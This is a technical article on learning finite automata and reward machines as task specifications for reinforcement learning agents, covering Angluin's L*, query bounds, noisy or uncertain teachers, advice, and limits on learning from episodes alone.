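# Learning finite automata as task specifications for reinforcement learning agents, and the role of human input

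## What a task automaton is and what a person can contribute to it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a reward that depends only on the last transition. Many tasks don't meet this last condition because they have several steps in a fixed order, and whether the final step deserves a reward depends on what came before it. One remedy is to give the agent a small finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states that records which steps are done. People first wrote these automata by hand. Researchers later tried to learn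 them from the agent's own episodes or from a teacher's answers, using methods that differ in how many episodes they need, how much human effort they require and how trustworthy the learned automaton is.

### The coffee task

The largest experiment in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) uses a five-by-five grid. A few cells contain coffee, a couch with a guest on it, a TV, a carpet or stairs. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. Its task is to bring coffee to the guest on the couch, turn on the TV and then climb the stairs. It receives a single reward for completing the whole sequence and nothing for completing part of it.

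This task needs a non-Markovian reward, meaning one that depends on the history of the episode, so an ordinary reward function on grid positions cannot express it. An agent that has done all its errands and an agent that has come straight from the corner make the same step from a neighbouring cell onto the stairs, so the function must give both the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent learns to go straight to the stairs. If it is zero, the agent is never rewarded for completing the task. Spreading the reward over the four stops doesn't help, because the agent would then be rewarded on every visit to the coffee cell and for making the stops in any order. A policy on positions is also inadequate because it prescribes one behaviour per cell, although the agent may need to step from the same cell towards the couch early in the episode and towards the stairs later.

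An automaton with five states repairs this:

- u0, nothing done yet; coffee leads to u1.
- u1, the agent has coffee; the couch leads to u2.
- u2, the guest has the coffee; the TV leads to u3.
- u3, the TV is on; the stairs lead to u4.
- u4, task complete.

Anything else the agent meets leaves the state as it is.

A label is the set of high-level features that hold at one step. In the coffee task, it is {coffee}, {TV}, or the empty set on a bare cell. The labelling function L maps each state of the environment to its label. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, usually with the rewards alongside. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set U of states, an initial state u0, an alphabet, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts the sequence if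 it ends in a state in F. A task automaton is a DFA that reads labels and accepts exactly the traces that complete the task. In the coffee task, F contains only u4.

Here is one possible episode, with the bare cells left out.

| Label | Automaton state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TV | u0 | 0 |
| coffee | u1 | 0 |
| carpet | u1 | 0 |
| stairs | u1 | 0 |
| couch | u2 | 0 |
| TV | u3 | 0 |
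| stairs | u4 | 1 |

The agent crosses the TV cell twice and the stairs twice. Only the second visit to each counts, and the automaton state distinguishes it from the first.

Abate and colleagues decided against using flags (one yes-or-no variable per feature) instead of an automaton, because an agent that does not yet know its task would need a flag for every feature. With 25 positions and five features, flags produce 25 × 2⁵ = 800 states, whereas an automaton with five states produces 25 × 5 = 125. Flags also do not record the order in which events happen.

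A reward machine is a finite automaton over labels, like a task automaton, but it outputs rewards instead of only accepting or rejecting. For the coffee task, it has the same five states, with a reward of 1 on the edge from u3 to u4 and 0 on every other edge. Reward machines are useful when a task has penalties or more than one reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), from the group that introduced the formalism in 2018, uses an office in which the agent must deliver coffee without stepping on any decoration. If the agent breaks a decoration, the machine moves to a terminal state that ends the episode without reward.

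As Toro Icarte and colleagues set out, such machines can express a reward only if it depends on the history through a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata can recognise. They cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some cell, with no upper bound. For episodes of bounded length, where such counts are also bounded, *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a finite automaton can encode every non-Markovian reward with finitely many values. But the proof gives a separate automaton state to each time step of each possible trajectory, and with four actions and twenty steps there are about a trillion action sequences. The useful property of the coffee task is therefore that five states are enough, since some automaton exists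 for every bounded task with finitely many reward values.

### Q-learning over pairs of states

Once the automaton is known, ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied to the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state s and an automaton state u. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves deterministically to u′ = δ(u, L(s′)). The reward now depends only on the last transition between pairs, so it is Markovian.

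Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that the agent can still expect after taking action a in state s. On the product MDP the table has one more index, and after each step the agent updates

Q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, u′, a′) ]

where r is the reward, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor. If u′ ends the task, the bracket contains r alone.

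The extra index lets the agent keep separate estimates for the same step in different automaton states. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and s is the cell just left of the stairs. An agent that steps right in state u3 completes the task, and Q(s, u3, right) rises to 0.5. If it takes the same step in u1 in another episode, it earns nothing, and Q(s, u1, right) stays at 0. Without the automaton, both experiences would update a single entry Q(s, right), which would rise to 0.5 and then fall to 0.25. That entry would measure how often the agent happened to have run its errands beforehand, so the agent could not use it to decide whether to step right in a given episode.

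The table becomes five times as large, with 500 entries instead of 100. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on an MDP also does so on the product. For tabular Q-learning, this requires that the agent keep trying every action in every pair. The construction is still the standard one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same joint space and likewise allows either Q-learning or a deep method to be run over it.

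A known automaton also lets the agent reuse its experience. If the agent crosses the couch cell before it has found any coffee, nothing happens, and plain Q-learning learns only that the couch is useless in u0. Under δ, however, the same step in u1 would have moved the automaton to u2. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this information in a method they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After every real step, the agent performs one update for each automaton state, as if it had been in that state, so a single step in the coffee task can yield five updates. With tabular Q-learning, the method still converges to an optimal policy.

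### Why learn the automaton at all

A person could write out this task's five states and four edges in about ten minutes, so the argument for learning automata rests on harder tasks. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes specifying a reward machine for a realistic robot task as laborious work that requires human experts and is prone to errors that lead to unintended behaviour. Abate and colleagues make the same complaint about handcrafted reward functions, especially where the designer only partly knows how the environment behaves. They add that a purely numerical reward is hard for a person to inspect.

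Toro Icarte and colleagues, by contrast, start from the premise that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so that person may as well write it in a form whose structure the agent can exploit. Where this holds, as it does for many simulators, there is little left to learn. Learning a task automaton makes sense when the reward comes from a source that can identify success but cannot supply the rule for it, such as a customer who knows a finished job when she sees one, or a sensor at the end of a production line. Experiments in the field mostly imitate this situation by hiding a known automaton from the agent.

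A learnt automaton also breaks the task into sub-tasks that the agent can master one at a time. It refers only to coffee, couch, TV and stairs, not to their locations, so it still applies after someone moves the furniture.

### Seven ways to help

Human knowledge can enter at several points. On the coffee task, the questions to a person might run as follows.

| Form of input | Example question | What comes back |
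|---|---|---|
| Labelling function | "Which places count as 'at the couch'?" | A rule that turns states into labels |
| Membership query | "Does coffee, couch, stairs complete the task?" | Yes or no (here, no) |
| Equivalence query | "Is this automaton exactly your task? If not, where does it go wrong?" | "Yes", or a counterexample |
| Preference query | "Which is better: coffee, couch, TV, stairs, or coffee, TV, couch, stairs?" | The first, the second, or equally good |
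| Demonstration | "Can you show me the task from start to finish?" | One or more successful episodes |
| Advice | "Is there anything that can never earn the reward?" | A partial rule |
| Human review | "This is what the agent has learnt. Does it look right?" | An opinion |

The labelling function is the easiest of these to overlook, because most papers assume it is given. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent could learn a reward machine from experience, but the method required detectors for the features that the machine may mention. Supplying detectors for coffee, couch, TV and stairs gives the learner a large hint, because it shows what the task might involve and leaves only the order to be learned. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, accordingly count both the automaton and the labelling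 function as manual engineering. They use a language model to write the reward machine from a description of the task and a vision-language model to find the features in images. Other recent work tries to do without given labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes machines that need no explicit labelling function, and Shehab and colleagues infer the labels and the machine together. The latter method uses no observed rewards either, but it needs to know how an agent that already performs the task well behaves after each history, so demonstrations replace the given labels.

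Membership and equivalence queries come from learning theory. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines them for any unknown set. In her poker example, the set contains all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query presents one pair and asks whether it belongs to the set. An equivalence query proposes a description of the whole set, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and the answer is either "yes" or a pair of hands that the description misclassifies. For a task automaton, the elements are traces and the description is a DFA. L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning automata, uses only these two kinds of query. In the theory, the answers can come from any source. In the system of Xu and colleagues, the teacher is the reinforcement learner, which answers by trying things out in the environment.

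Membership queries suit people fairly well. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases, but cautioned that it may be hard for a program to produce a realistic case, such as an artificial X-ray image of a tumour. A program would not have this difficulty with a list of four errands.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces membership queries, in which the teacher judges a single attempt, with preference queries, in which the teacher compares two. Its algorithm, REMAP, can also produce reward machines. A person may answer these comparisons wrongly when a task gives reward only at the end. An attempt that completes only the coffee and couch steps earns nothing, and neither does one that completes only the coffee step, so the correct answer is "equally good", but a person may well prefer the attempt that got further.

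Advice is weaker than a specification and so easier to give. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) encodes it as a DFA that separates the label sequences that may earn a positive reward from those that certainly will not. For example, the advice "The agent earns no reward until it has fetched coffee" needs a DFA with only two states. It doesn't specify what role the couch, the TV or the stairs play in the task, but it rules out every candidate automaton that rewards an agent that has not fetched coffee. A language model supplies the advice in that work, but a person could do so just as well.

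### A review is not an equivalence query

In both the third and last rows of the table, somebody looks at a proposed automaton and says whether it is right. But a learner with a human reviewer still needs another way to get its equivalence queries answered.

A learner might have the four errands right but miss that the couch comes before the TV, so that its automaton accepts coffee, TV, couch, stairs. In the theory, an equivalence query is certain to expose the error and return a sequence on which the automaton and the task disagree, perhaps that one, which the learner can use to revise its hypothesis. A person reviewing the automaton's diagram might not do either. She may see the right four words, find the diagram plausible and approve it. Or she may sense an error and reject the diagram without naming a sequence, which rules out that automaton but doesn't show which of the many others is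 correct. Angluin also defines a restricted equivalence query, which is answered only with yes or no, but even that answer is always true.

Answering an equivalence query correctly is harder than it looks. The coffee automaton accepts infinitely many traces, since the agent may wander for any length of time between errands. To say "yes" truthfully, a person has to know that the automaton treats every one of them correctly. Someone with so precise an idea of the task could probably have drawn the automaton herself. Angluin wrote in 1988 that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries from a domain expert. She suggested checking the hypothesis on randomly drawn, classified examples instead, which gives only an approximate guarantee.

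A reviewer can do better than the theory's oracle by pointing at an edge and saying "the guest gets the coffee before the TV goes on", which corrects a whole family of sequences at once. Abate and colleagues have their agent learn alone, and they expect an expert to help more readily and efficiently by looking at the finished automaton than by answering many separate queries during learning. They also claim that a person can readily verify from the automaton that the agent has learnt the task without misspecification. The first claim is plausible for an automaton with five states in a row. The second needs evidence about how often reviewers miss an error, but their experiments measure how fast and how correctly the program learns, and involve no reviewers.

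## Theory: what membership and equivalence queries guarantee

Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that her algorithm L* learns any task automaton exactly if a teacher answers every membership and equivalence query correctly. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the automaton and the length of the counterexamples. People, environments and language models answer less reliably, and the harm done by a wrong or missing answer depends on how L* uses it.

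### L* on two errands

A shorter version of the coffee task has two errands, fetching coffee and then climbing the stairs. Its labels are c for coffee and s for stairs, and a trace completes the task if an s appears anywhere after a c. The correct automaton has three states (no coffee yet, coffee in hand, task complete). The learner knows the two labels but not the number of states.

Two beginnings of a trace lead to the same state of the smallest correct automaton exactly when the same continuations complete the task after each. For example, c and cc lead to the same state. The empty trace, written λ, and c lead to different states, because s completes the task after c but not after λ. The learner cannot try every continuation, so it keeps a short list and adds to it when it has to.

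It stores the teacher's answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell holds the answer to the membership query for the prefix followed by the suffix (1 for yes, 0 for no). The upper rows belong to the prefixes that the learner uses as states. The lower rows belong to the same prefixes extended by one label, and they show where the transitions lead. The learner needs the table to meet two conditions:

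- The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that the learner lacks, and the learner moves that prefix to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after both are extended by the same label. If they don't, the learner has merged two different states, and it adds a suffix that separates them.

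Once both conditions hold, the learner can build a hypothesis automaton from the table. Each distinct upper row is a state, and the row of λ is the initial state. A state is accepting if its entry in the λ column is 1. Reading the label a moves the automaton from the row of a prefix p to the row of pa.

For the two errands, the learner starts with λ as its only prefix and only suffix. It asks about λ, c and s, and the teacher answers "no" to all three. All rows are equal, so the table is closed and consistent, and the hypothesis has a single state that rejects everything.

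The teacher answers the first equivalence query with the counterexample cs. Following the steps in Kushwaha and Joshi's *Angluin's Algorithm*, the learner adds cs and all its prefixes to the upper part, which now holds λ, c and cs. This requires four new membership queries, which show that cs, csc and css complete the task and cc does not.

The table is now inconsistent because the prefixes λ and c both have the row 0, but appending s to them gives strings with different answers, 0 for s and 1 for cs. The learner therefore adds s as a second suffix. It already has three of the seven entries in the new column, and it queries the other four: ss, ccs, cscs and csss.

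| Part | Prefix | Followed by nothing (λ) | Followed by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | λ | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | c | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | cs | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | s | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | cc | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | csc | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | css | 1 | 1 |

The three upper rows now differ, and every lower row matches one of them. The row of s equals that of λ, so stairs without coffee leave the automaton in its initial state. The row of cc equals that of c, so a second coffee changes nothing. The teacher answers "yes" to the second equivalence query, so the learner finishes after 11 distinct membership queries and 2 equivalence queries.

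### The number of questions

Let n be the number of states of the smallest correct automaton, k the number of labels and m the length of the longest counterexample. Prefixes with different rows lead to different states of the correct automaton, so the table never has more than n distinct upper rows. Each counterexample adds at least one new distinct row, because the enlarged table contradicts the old hypothesis. The learner therefore makes at most n equivalence queries, including the last one, which the teacher answers "yes".

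The size of the table limits the number of membership queries. At most n − 1 counterexamples add up to m prefixes each, and λ and the repairs for closedness add at most n more. The lower part multiplies the number of rows by at most k + 1, and there are at most n suffixes. L* therefore asks at most

(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n

membership queries. For the two errands this gives 63, far above the 11 that the learner needed. With a counterexample of 100 steps instead of two, the limit rises to 1,827. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a counterexample may be a whole episode of wandering.

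Rivest and Schapire, whom Balcázar (1996) credits with a more efficient algorithm in 1993, eliminated most of this work. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) describes the method. The learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefix that its hypothesis treats as equivalent, and asks whether the result still completes the task. Suppose the hypothesis rejects everything and the counterexample is ssccsc. The hypothesis has only one state, so the replacement is always λ and the learner cuts labels off the front. The remainder csc completes the task but sc does not, so the first c in csc makes a difference that the table does not yet show. Adding the suffix sc to the table will reveal it.

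The answers are "yes" at one end of the counterexample and "no" at the other, so a binary search finds such a cut in about log₂ m queries. The learner then adds one suffix instead of m prefixes. The upper part never holds more than n prefixes, and the limit falls to

n(kn + 1) + (n − 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉.

For three states, two labels and a counterexample of 100 steps, the method needs 35 queries instead of 1,827. For the counterexample cs, both approaches need 11 queries.

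The factor k can still be large, since five features that can occur in any combination give 32 labels. The bounds also apply to reward machines. Xu and colleagues turn a reward machine with n states into a DFA with n + 1 states that reads pairs of a label and a reward, which multiplies the size of the alphabet by the number of reward values. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* replaces membership queries with preference queries, and the number of queries remains polynomial.

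### Why the learner needs both kinds of query

A learner that can ask only membership queries cannot know when to stop, because a larger automaton can always match every answer so far and differ on some longer sequence. If the learner knows that the automaton has at most n states, it can ask about every sequence of up to 2n − 2 labels, because two different automata of that size always give different results for at least one of them. For three states and two labels, that is 31 sequences, but the number grows exponentially with n.

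Choosing questions more cleverly does not, in general, avoid this growth. Consider a combination lock that opens for only one sequence of 20 labels, each c or s. A 22-state automaton describes this lock. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations and each "no" excludes only one, so in the worst case the learner needs 1,048,575 membership queries. With an equivalence query, the learner can propose the automaton that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the combination.

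Angluin showed that the same lower bound holds if the learner may also propose automata but receives only "yes" or "no" in reply. This happens when a human reviewer rejects a diagram without giving a sequence that it gets wrong. L* depends on such counterexamples for its efficiency.

Errands are much easier to learn than locks, because the agent may do other things in between. Suppose the learner knows that the task consists of at most d errands in a fixed order, chosen from k features, and that nothing can spoil it. A sequence that lists all k features d times contains every possible list of errands in order, so it must complete the task. The learner can then delete one entry at a time, ask whether the shorter sequence still completes the task, and restore the entry if the answer is "no". This leaves only the list of errands after at most dk membership queries and no equivalence queries.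 Prior knowledge of the task's form replaces the equivalence queries. If that form is wrong, for instance because stepping on a decoration ends the episode, the method fails.

Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, settled an open question by proving that equivalence queries alone do not suffice. Her proof uses strings of bits divided into b blocks, each with two halves of b bits. In each block, the bit at one fixed position in the first half must equal the bit at the same position in the second half. This position can differ between blocks and the learner doesn't know it, so there are bᵇ candidate languages. An automaton for any one of them has to remember only one bit per block and needs 3b² + 2 states.

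If the learner proposes an automaton of moderate size and b is large, the automaton has too few states to remember a whole half-block, so it must make one of two mistakes. It may reject a string whose halves match completely in every block. All the candidates accept that string, so the counterexample excludes none of them. Otherwise, it accepts a string whose halves differ in more than a quarter of the positions in every block. At most a fraction (3/4)ᵇ of the candidates accept such a string, and the counterexample excludes only those. At b = 40, that is about one candidate in 100,000. A teacher who always picks these counterexamples can force the learner to make more than any polynomial number of queries.

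The proof needs an unhelpful teacher and large automata (4,802 states at b = 40). Sakamoto reports that Bergadano and Varricchio showed in 1995 that equivalence queries are enough for polynomial learning if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. A cooperative person might come close to doing this on a small task, but would still have to notice that the automaton is wrong.

### Random tests in place of an equivalence query

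When the learner uses the randomly drawn, classified traces that Angluin suggested, any trace that the hypothesis misclassifies serves as the counterexample. If the hypothesis classifies all of them correctly, the learner stops and returns it. In place of the k-th equivalence query (k now counts queries, not labels), the learner needs

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2)

labelled samples, rounded up. Here ε is the share of traces that the final automaton may misclassify, and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target.

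If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of the traces, it passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is no more than e^(−εq). With q from the formula, e^(−εq) equals δ/2ᵏ. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the equivalence queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore returns an automaton that is wrong on at most a share ε of the traces. Learning theorists call such a result probably approximately correct.

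With ε and δ both at 5%, the first equivalence query takes up to 74 samples and the second up to 88. Checking the hypotheses for the two errands can therefore require classifying up to 162 traces, compared with 11 membership queries to build them. Judging a random sample is as much work for a person as answering a membership query, so most of the person's effort would go into checking.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples come from. Suppose the samples are episodes from an untrained agent that completes the task once in 1,000 attempts. An automaton that rejects everything is wrong on 0.1% of these traces and passes the first 74 tests with probability of about 93%. If it passes, the learner would return it, and the theorem would still hold because 0.1% is well below the allowed 5%, but the agent would have learnt nothing about its task.

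Training also changes the distribution of traces. An agent that learns from the automaton seeks out traces that the automaton accepts. If the automaton wrongly accepts a shortcut that random episodes rarely contain, the trained agent may take that shortcut in every episode. An error rate of 5% during sampling therefore does not limit the error rate after training. A learner can reduce the problem by drawing new samples from the trained agent and testing again, but each new guarantee covers only the agent that supplied the samples.

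### Wrong answers

L*, Rivest and Schapire's improvement and the sampling formula all assume that the teacher's answers are correct. At the end of her 1988 paper, Angluin warned that in any practical setting, answers to all types of query are likely to contain errors. She distinguished random errors from those that reflect the teacher's consistent ignorance or bias.

Repetition helps against random errors. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 membership answers in the example are right is only 31%. If the learner asks each question seven times and takes the majority answer, that chance rises to 97%, but this requires 77 answers. A noisy sensor's errors may be independent, but a person who misunderstands the task or remembers her earlier answer will probably give the same wrong answer seven times.

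Even one wrong answer can change the learnt task. Suppose the teacher wrongly says that ccs does not complete the task. The row of cc in the finished table is then 0, 0, the same as the row of λ, and L* builds a three-state automaton in which a second coffee cancels the first. The table is closed and consistent, so L* does not detect the error. An exact equivalence query would expose it, but random tests may miss it if the agent rarely passes the coffee twice before climbing the stairs.

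A teacher might also be wrong only about ccs and answer the equivalence queries consistently with that mistake. L* then learns exactly the slightly different task she has in mind. The smallest automaton for that task has seven states instead of three, because it has to recognise the exact sequence ccs and treat every other sequence as before. If a learned automaton is much larger than its designers expected, they therefore have a reason to recheck the teacher's answers.

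### Teachers who answer "don't know"

A teacher who is unsure about ccs could say so. Leucker (2007) describes a setting in which the teacher may answer a membership query with "don't know". Stan and colleagues published an algorithm for such teachers in February 2026. They assume a class of acceptable languages rather than a single correct one. The teacher answers "yes" if all the acceptable languages contain the sequence, "no" if none does, and otherwise may answer "don't know". Instead of an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its hypothesis belongs to this class.

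The teacher may also state implications, such as "if ccs completes the task, so does cccs", without knowing whether either sequence completes it. Stan and colleagues designed this option for verifying distributed systems, where a program can compute such implications. A person could sometimes supply them too, since seeing that an extra step does no harm is often easier than deciding whether a long sequence succeeds.

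The algorithm keeps an observation table with blanks and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The solver chooses which prefixes to use as states and fills in the blanks so that the table is closed, the chosen prefixes have different rows and all the implications hold. If it finds a solution, the learner proposes the resulting automaton. If there is none, the solver returns a small set of contradictory constraints, which the learner uses to decide which prefixes to add.

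Stan and colleagues prove that if some acceptable language has an automaton with n states, the algorithm stops after at most n − 1 of these additions and returns an acceptable automaton, though not necessarily the smallest. In the worst case, the number of prefixes grows exponentially. Analysing a counterexample can also take a number of queries proportional to its length, because the blanks prevent binary search. The worst case is less likely when the teacher leaves few questions open, and if she leaves none open, the algorithm behaves essentially like L* with Rivest and Schapire's improvement. They tested the algorithm, always with a program as the teacher, on a benchmark in which the learner must find a language that contains one given language and excludes another. It solved 98% of the problems in an average of 6 seconds, compared with 96% and 24 seconds for an earlier program.

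In this theory, "don't know" means only that the teacher would accept either answer. If the entry for ccs is blank, the solver can enter 1, so that a second coffee changes nothing, or 0, so that it cancels the first. Both tables give a valid automaton with three states. The guarantee doesn't cover a task with a definite answer that the teacher doesn't know, because the learner may choose the wrong one and she may be unable to object when it presents the automaton.

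### Advice given in advance

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, August 2025) lets the teacher state rules before learning begins, such as that a second coffee never matters. A person may find it easier to state such a rule once than to answer several queries about it. Fica and Otop argue that choosing queries better can reduce their number only to a limited extent, because the learner must still identify one of exponentially many automata, so further reductions require additional information.

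Their advice consists of rewriting rules. The rule cc → c means that replacing cc with c anywhere in a sequence never changes whether the sequence completes the task. The rule ss → s means the same for the stairs. Before it asks a membership query, the learner shortens the sequence until no rule applies. Two sequences with the same shortened form must have the same answer, so the learner asks about only one of them. In the example, cc reduces to c, ss reduces to s, and css, ccs and csss all reduce to cs, so the two rules save 5 of the 11 membership queries. This step requires that each sequence have only one shortened form, whatever order the learner applies the rules in.

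Advice can also replace some equivalence queries. Fica and Otop prove that a minimal automaton satisfies a set of rules exactly when, from each of its states, the two sides of every rule lead to the same state. The learner can check this quickly without the teacher. The automaton in which a second coffee cancels the first fails the check, because from its initial state cc leads back to the start and c leads to the coffee state. These two states differ on the continuation s, so the hypothesis must be wrong about either ccs or cs. One membership query shows which string is wrong, and that string is the counterexample. This method works with any version of L*, and Fica and Otop report that it substantially reduced the number of queries in their experiments.

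The advice can be incomplete, but the method assumes that it is true. If the guest wants two coffees, the rule cc → c makes the learner discard the correct automaton before presenting it to the teacher in an equivalence query, whereas a later equivalence query can still reveal a single wrong membership answer. A person who gives advice should therefore include only facts she is sure of.

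## Theory: what cannot be learnt from episodes alone

An agent that learns alone has only the traces of its own episodes, which are positive if they earned the reward and negative if they did not. Learning an automaton from these traces can fail in two ways. The traces may determine the right automaton, but computing it may take too long. Or the traces may fit several different tasks equally well, in which case faster computation doesn't help.

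### The smallest automaton that fits

A learner can easily find an automaton that fits the traces by building a tree with one state for every beginning of a trace it has seen and marking the states where the reward arrived. Such a tree only memorises the episodes, so learners usually look for the smallest automaton that fits, because a compact rule may also hold for new traces. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the amount of data, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

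Gold's proof was about Mealy machines, which, like reward machines, produce their outputs on transitions. A Mealy machine can be smaller than the DFA for the same task. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found that two published adaptations of the proof to DFAs were wrong for this reason, and gave a correct proof that needs only two labels. Finding a fairly small automaton is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) showed that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the size of its answer within any fixed power of the smallest size.

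A reinforcement learning agent has more information than these proofs assume. It receives a reward or a zero after every step, so it has a label for every prefix of its trace, not just the whole trace. But Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete with this extra information, even if the data come from one long run with two labels.

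### Five or ten states

These results describe how computing time grows in the worst case, and they don't rule out learning an automaton of a given small size. With n states and k labels there are n^(nk) possible transition tables, and the learner can check each against the traces quickly. Five states and two labels give about 9.8 million tables, few enough for a computer to try them all, while ten states and two labels give 10²⁰. The coffee task, with five states and six labels (five features and the bare cell), gives about 9 × 10²⁰.

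*A Multivariate Analysis of Some DFA Problems* (Fernau, Heggernes and Villanger, 2013) shows that the time needed to find an automaton grows only polynomially with the data if the numbers of states and labels are both fixed. If the number of labels can grow, the problem is NP-complete even for two states. A designer who adds detectors for more features can therefore make the automaton harder to find, even though the task has not changed.

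On typical data, SAT solvers do much better than trying every table. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, generated random problems with two labels and 50 labelled sequences per state. One version of their program took an average of 0.05 seconds for five states and 17 seconds for ten. Within 20 minutes, it solved 97% of the problems with 13 states but only 5% of those with 16. Automata with five or ten states can thus be found quickly when there are few labels, but the time needed rises steeply soon afterwards.

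A learner can also give up the guarantee of finding the smallest automaton whatever the data. The algorithm in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) starts from a tree of all the traces and merges two states whenever the data don't contradict the merge. It always runs in polynomial time, and it returns the smallest correct machine if the traces visit every state, take every transition and contain evidence against every wrong merge. On grids with three, four and five task phases, it took 1.3, 3.9 and 56.1 seconds.

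Even an exact solver may return the wrong task if it has too few traces. In the earlier example of two errands, coffee (c) and then stairs (s), the agent might have seen the empty trace, c and s fail and cs succeed. The smallest automata that fit these traces have three states, but there are 54 of them, each describing a different task. In one, a second coffee cancels the first, and in another, climbing the stairs twice is enough. Five more traces (ss, cc, ccs, csc and css) eliminate all but the right one. More episodes therefore solve this problem, provided the agent can produce those traces in its environment.

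### The reachable part

Abate and colleagues prove that an agent can recover the part of the task automaton that it can reach in its environment, but possibly nothing more. The reachable part consists of the states and transitions that occur on at least one trace possible in that environment. The proof assumes that the agent knows which steps are possible in the product MDP and can even see the automaton state. For each possible step from (s, u) to (s′, u′), the agent draws an edge from u to u′ with the label L(s′). Once it has done this for every possible step, further observation cannot reveal any missing transitions.

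The missing part can matter when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose the true task in the coffee office forbids stepping on decorations, but all the decorations in the training office are behind a locked door. No trace contains a decoration, so the agent cannot learn the prohibition. It behaves perfectly in training but may step on decorations in another office where it can reach them.

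### The carpet example

An environment can also make two different tasks look the same. Abate and colleagues call two product MDPs observationally equivalent if, for every sequence of actions, they give the same probability to every sequence of observations (positions and rewards). Two automata that accept exactly the same traces always produce equivalent products, which is harmless. But automata for different tasks can also produce equivalent products, which the paper proves using an environment where the agent must cross a carpet immediately before reaching a required feature.

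In this example, the stairs are that feature, and every cell next to them has carpet. Automaton A is the five-state coffee automaton. Automaton B has an extra state between u3 and u4, so after the TV the agent must step on a carpet before the stairs can complete the task.

| Trace (bare cells left out) | Possible in this grid? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, couch, TV, carpet, stairs | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
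| coffee, couch, TV, stairs | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The automata A and B disagree only on traces that the agent cannot produce. For any set of episodes D from this grid, P(D | A) = P(D | B), so by Bayes' rule seeing D does not change the odds between A and B. Collecting more episodes would help if a revealing trace were merely rare. A trace that turns up once in 1,000 episodes has only about a 0.7% chance of being missed in 5,000 independent episodes. But the revealing traces here are impossible, so no number of episodes will include one. Abate and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot in general verify that it has found the true automaton, even if it knows the environment and the product exactly.

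A learner can still choose between A and B by a rule of thumb. Abate and colleagues remove labels that the observed traces don't require, which favours A. A is a reasonable guess about what people want, but the rewards don't support it over B. If the carpet is a doormat on which the robot should clean its wheels before going upstairs, B is the true task and the rule removes a real requirement.

Wu and colleagues use a different rule for agents that see only part of their environment's state. In one example, an agent is rewarded for entering a room whose door opens only if the agent has found a key. A method that learns from rewards alone may make the key part of the task. Their method first learns a separate automaton that predicts the agent's next observation, then adds to the reward machine only the extra memory needed to predict the rewards. On a 25-by-25 grid with 1,000 traces, this reduced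 the learnt reward machine from 218 states to 2. The method treats the key as a requirement of the environment rather than the task, but "enter the room" and "fetch the key, then enter the room" earn the same rewards here. If fetching the key was also part of the intended task, the smaller machine is wrong.

### Settling the question from outside

In the training grid, the same behaviour is best under automata A and B, so the choice between them makes no difference. But if somebody removes the carpet, an agent with automaton B makes a detour to another carpet before climbing the stairs. If there is no other carpet, it never treats the task as complete.

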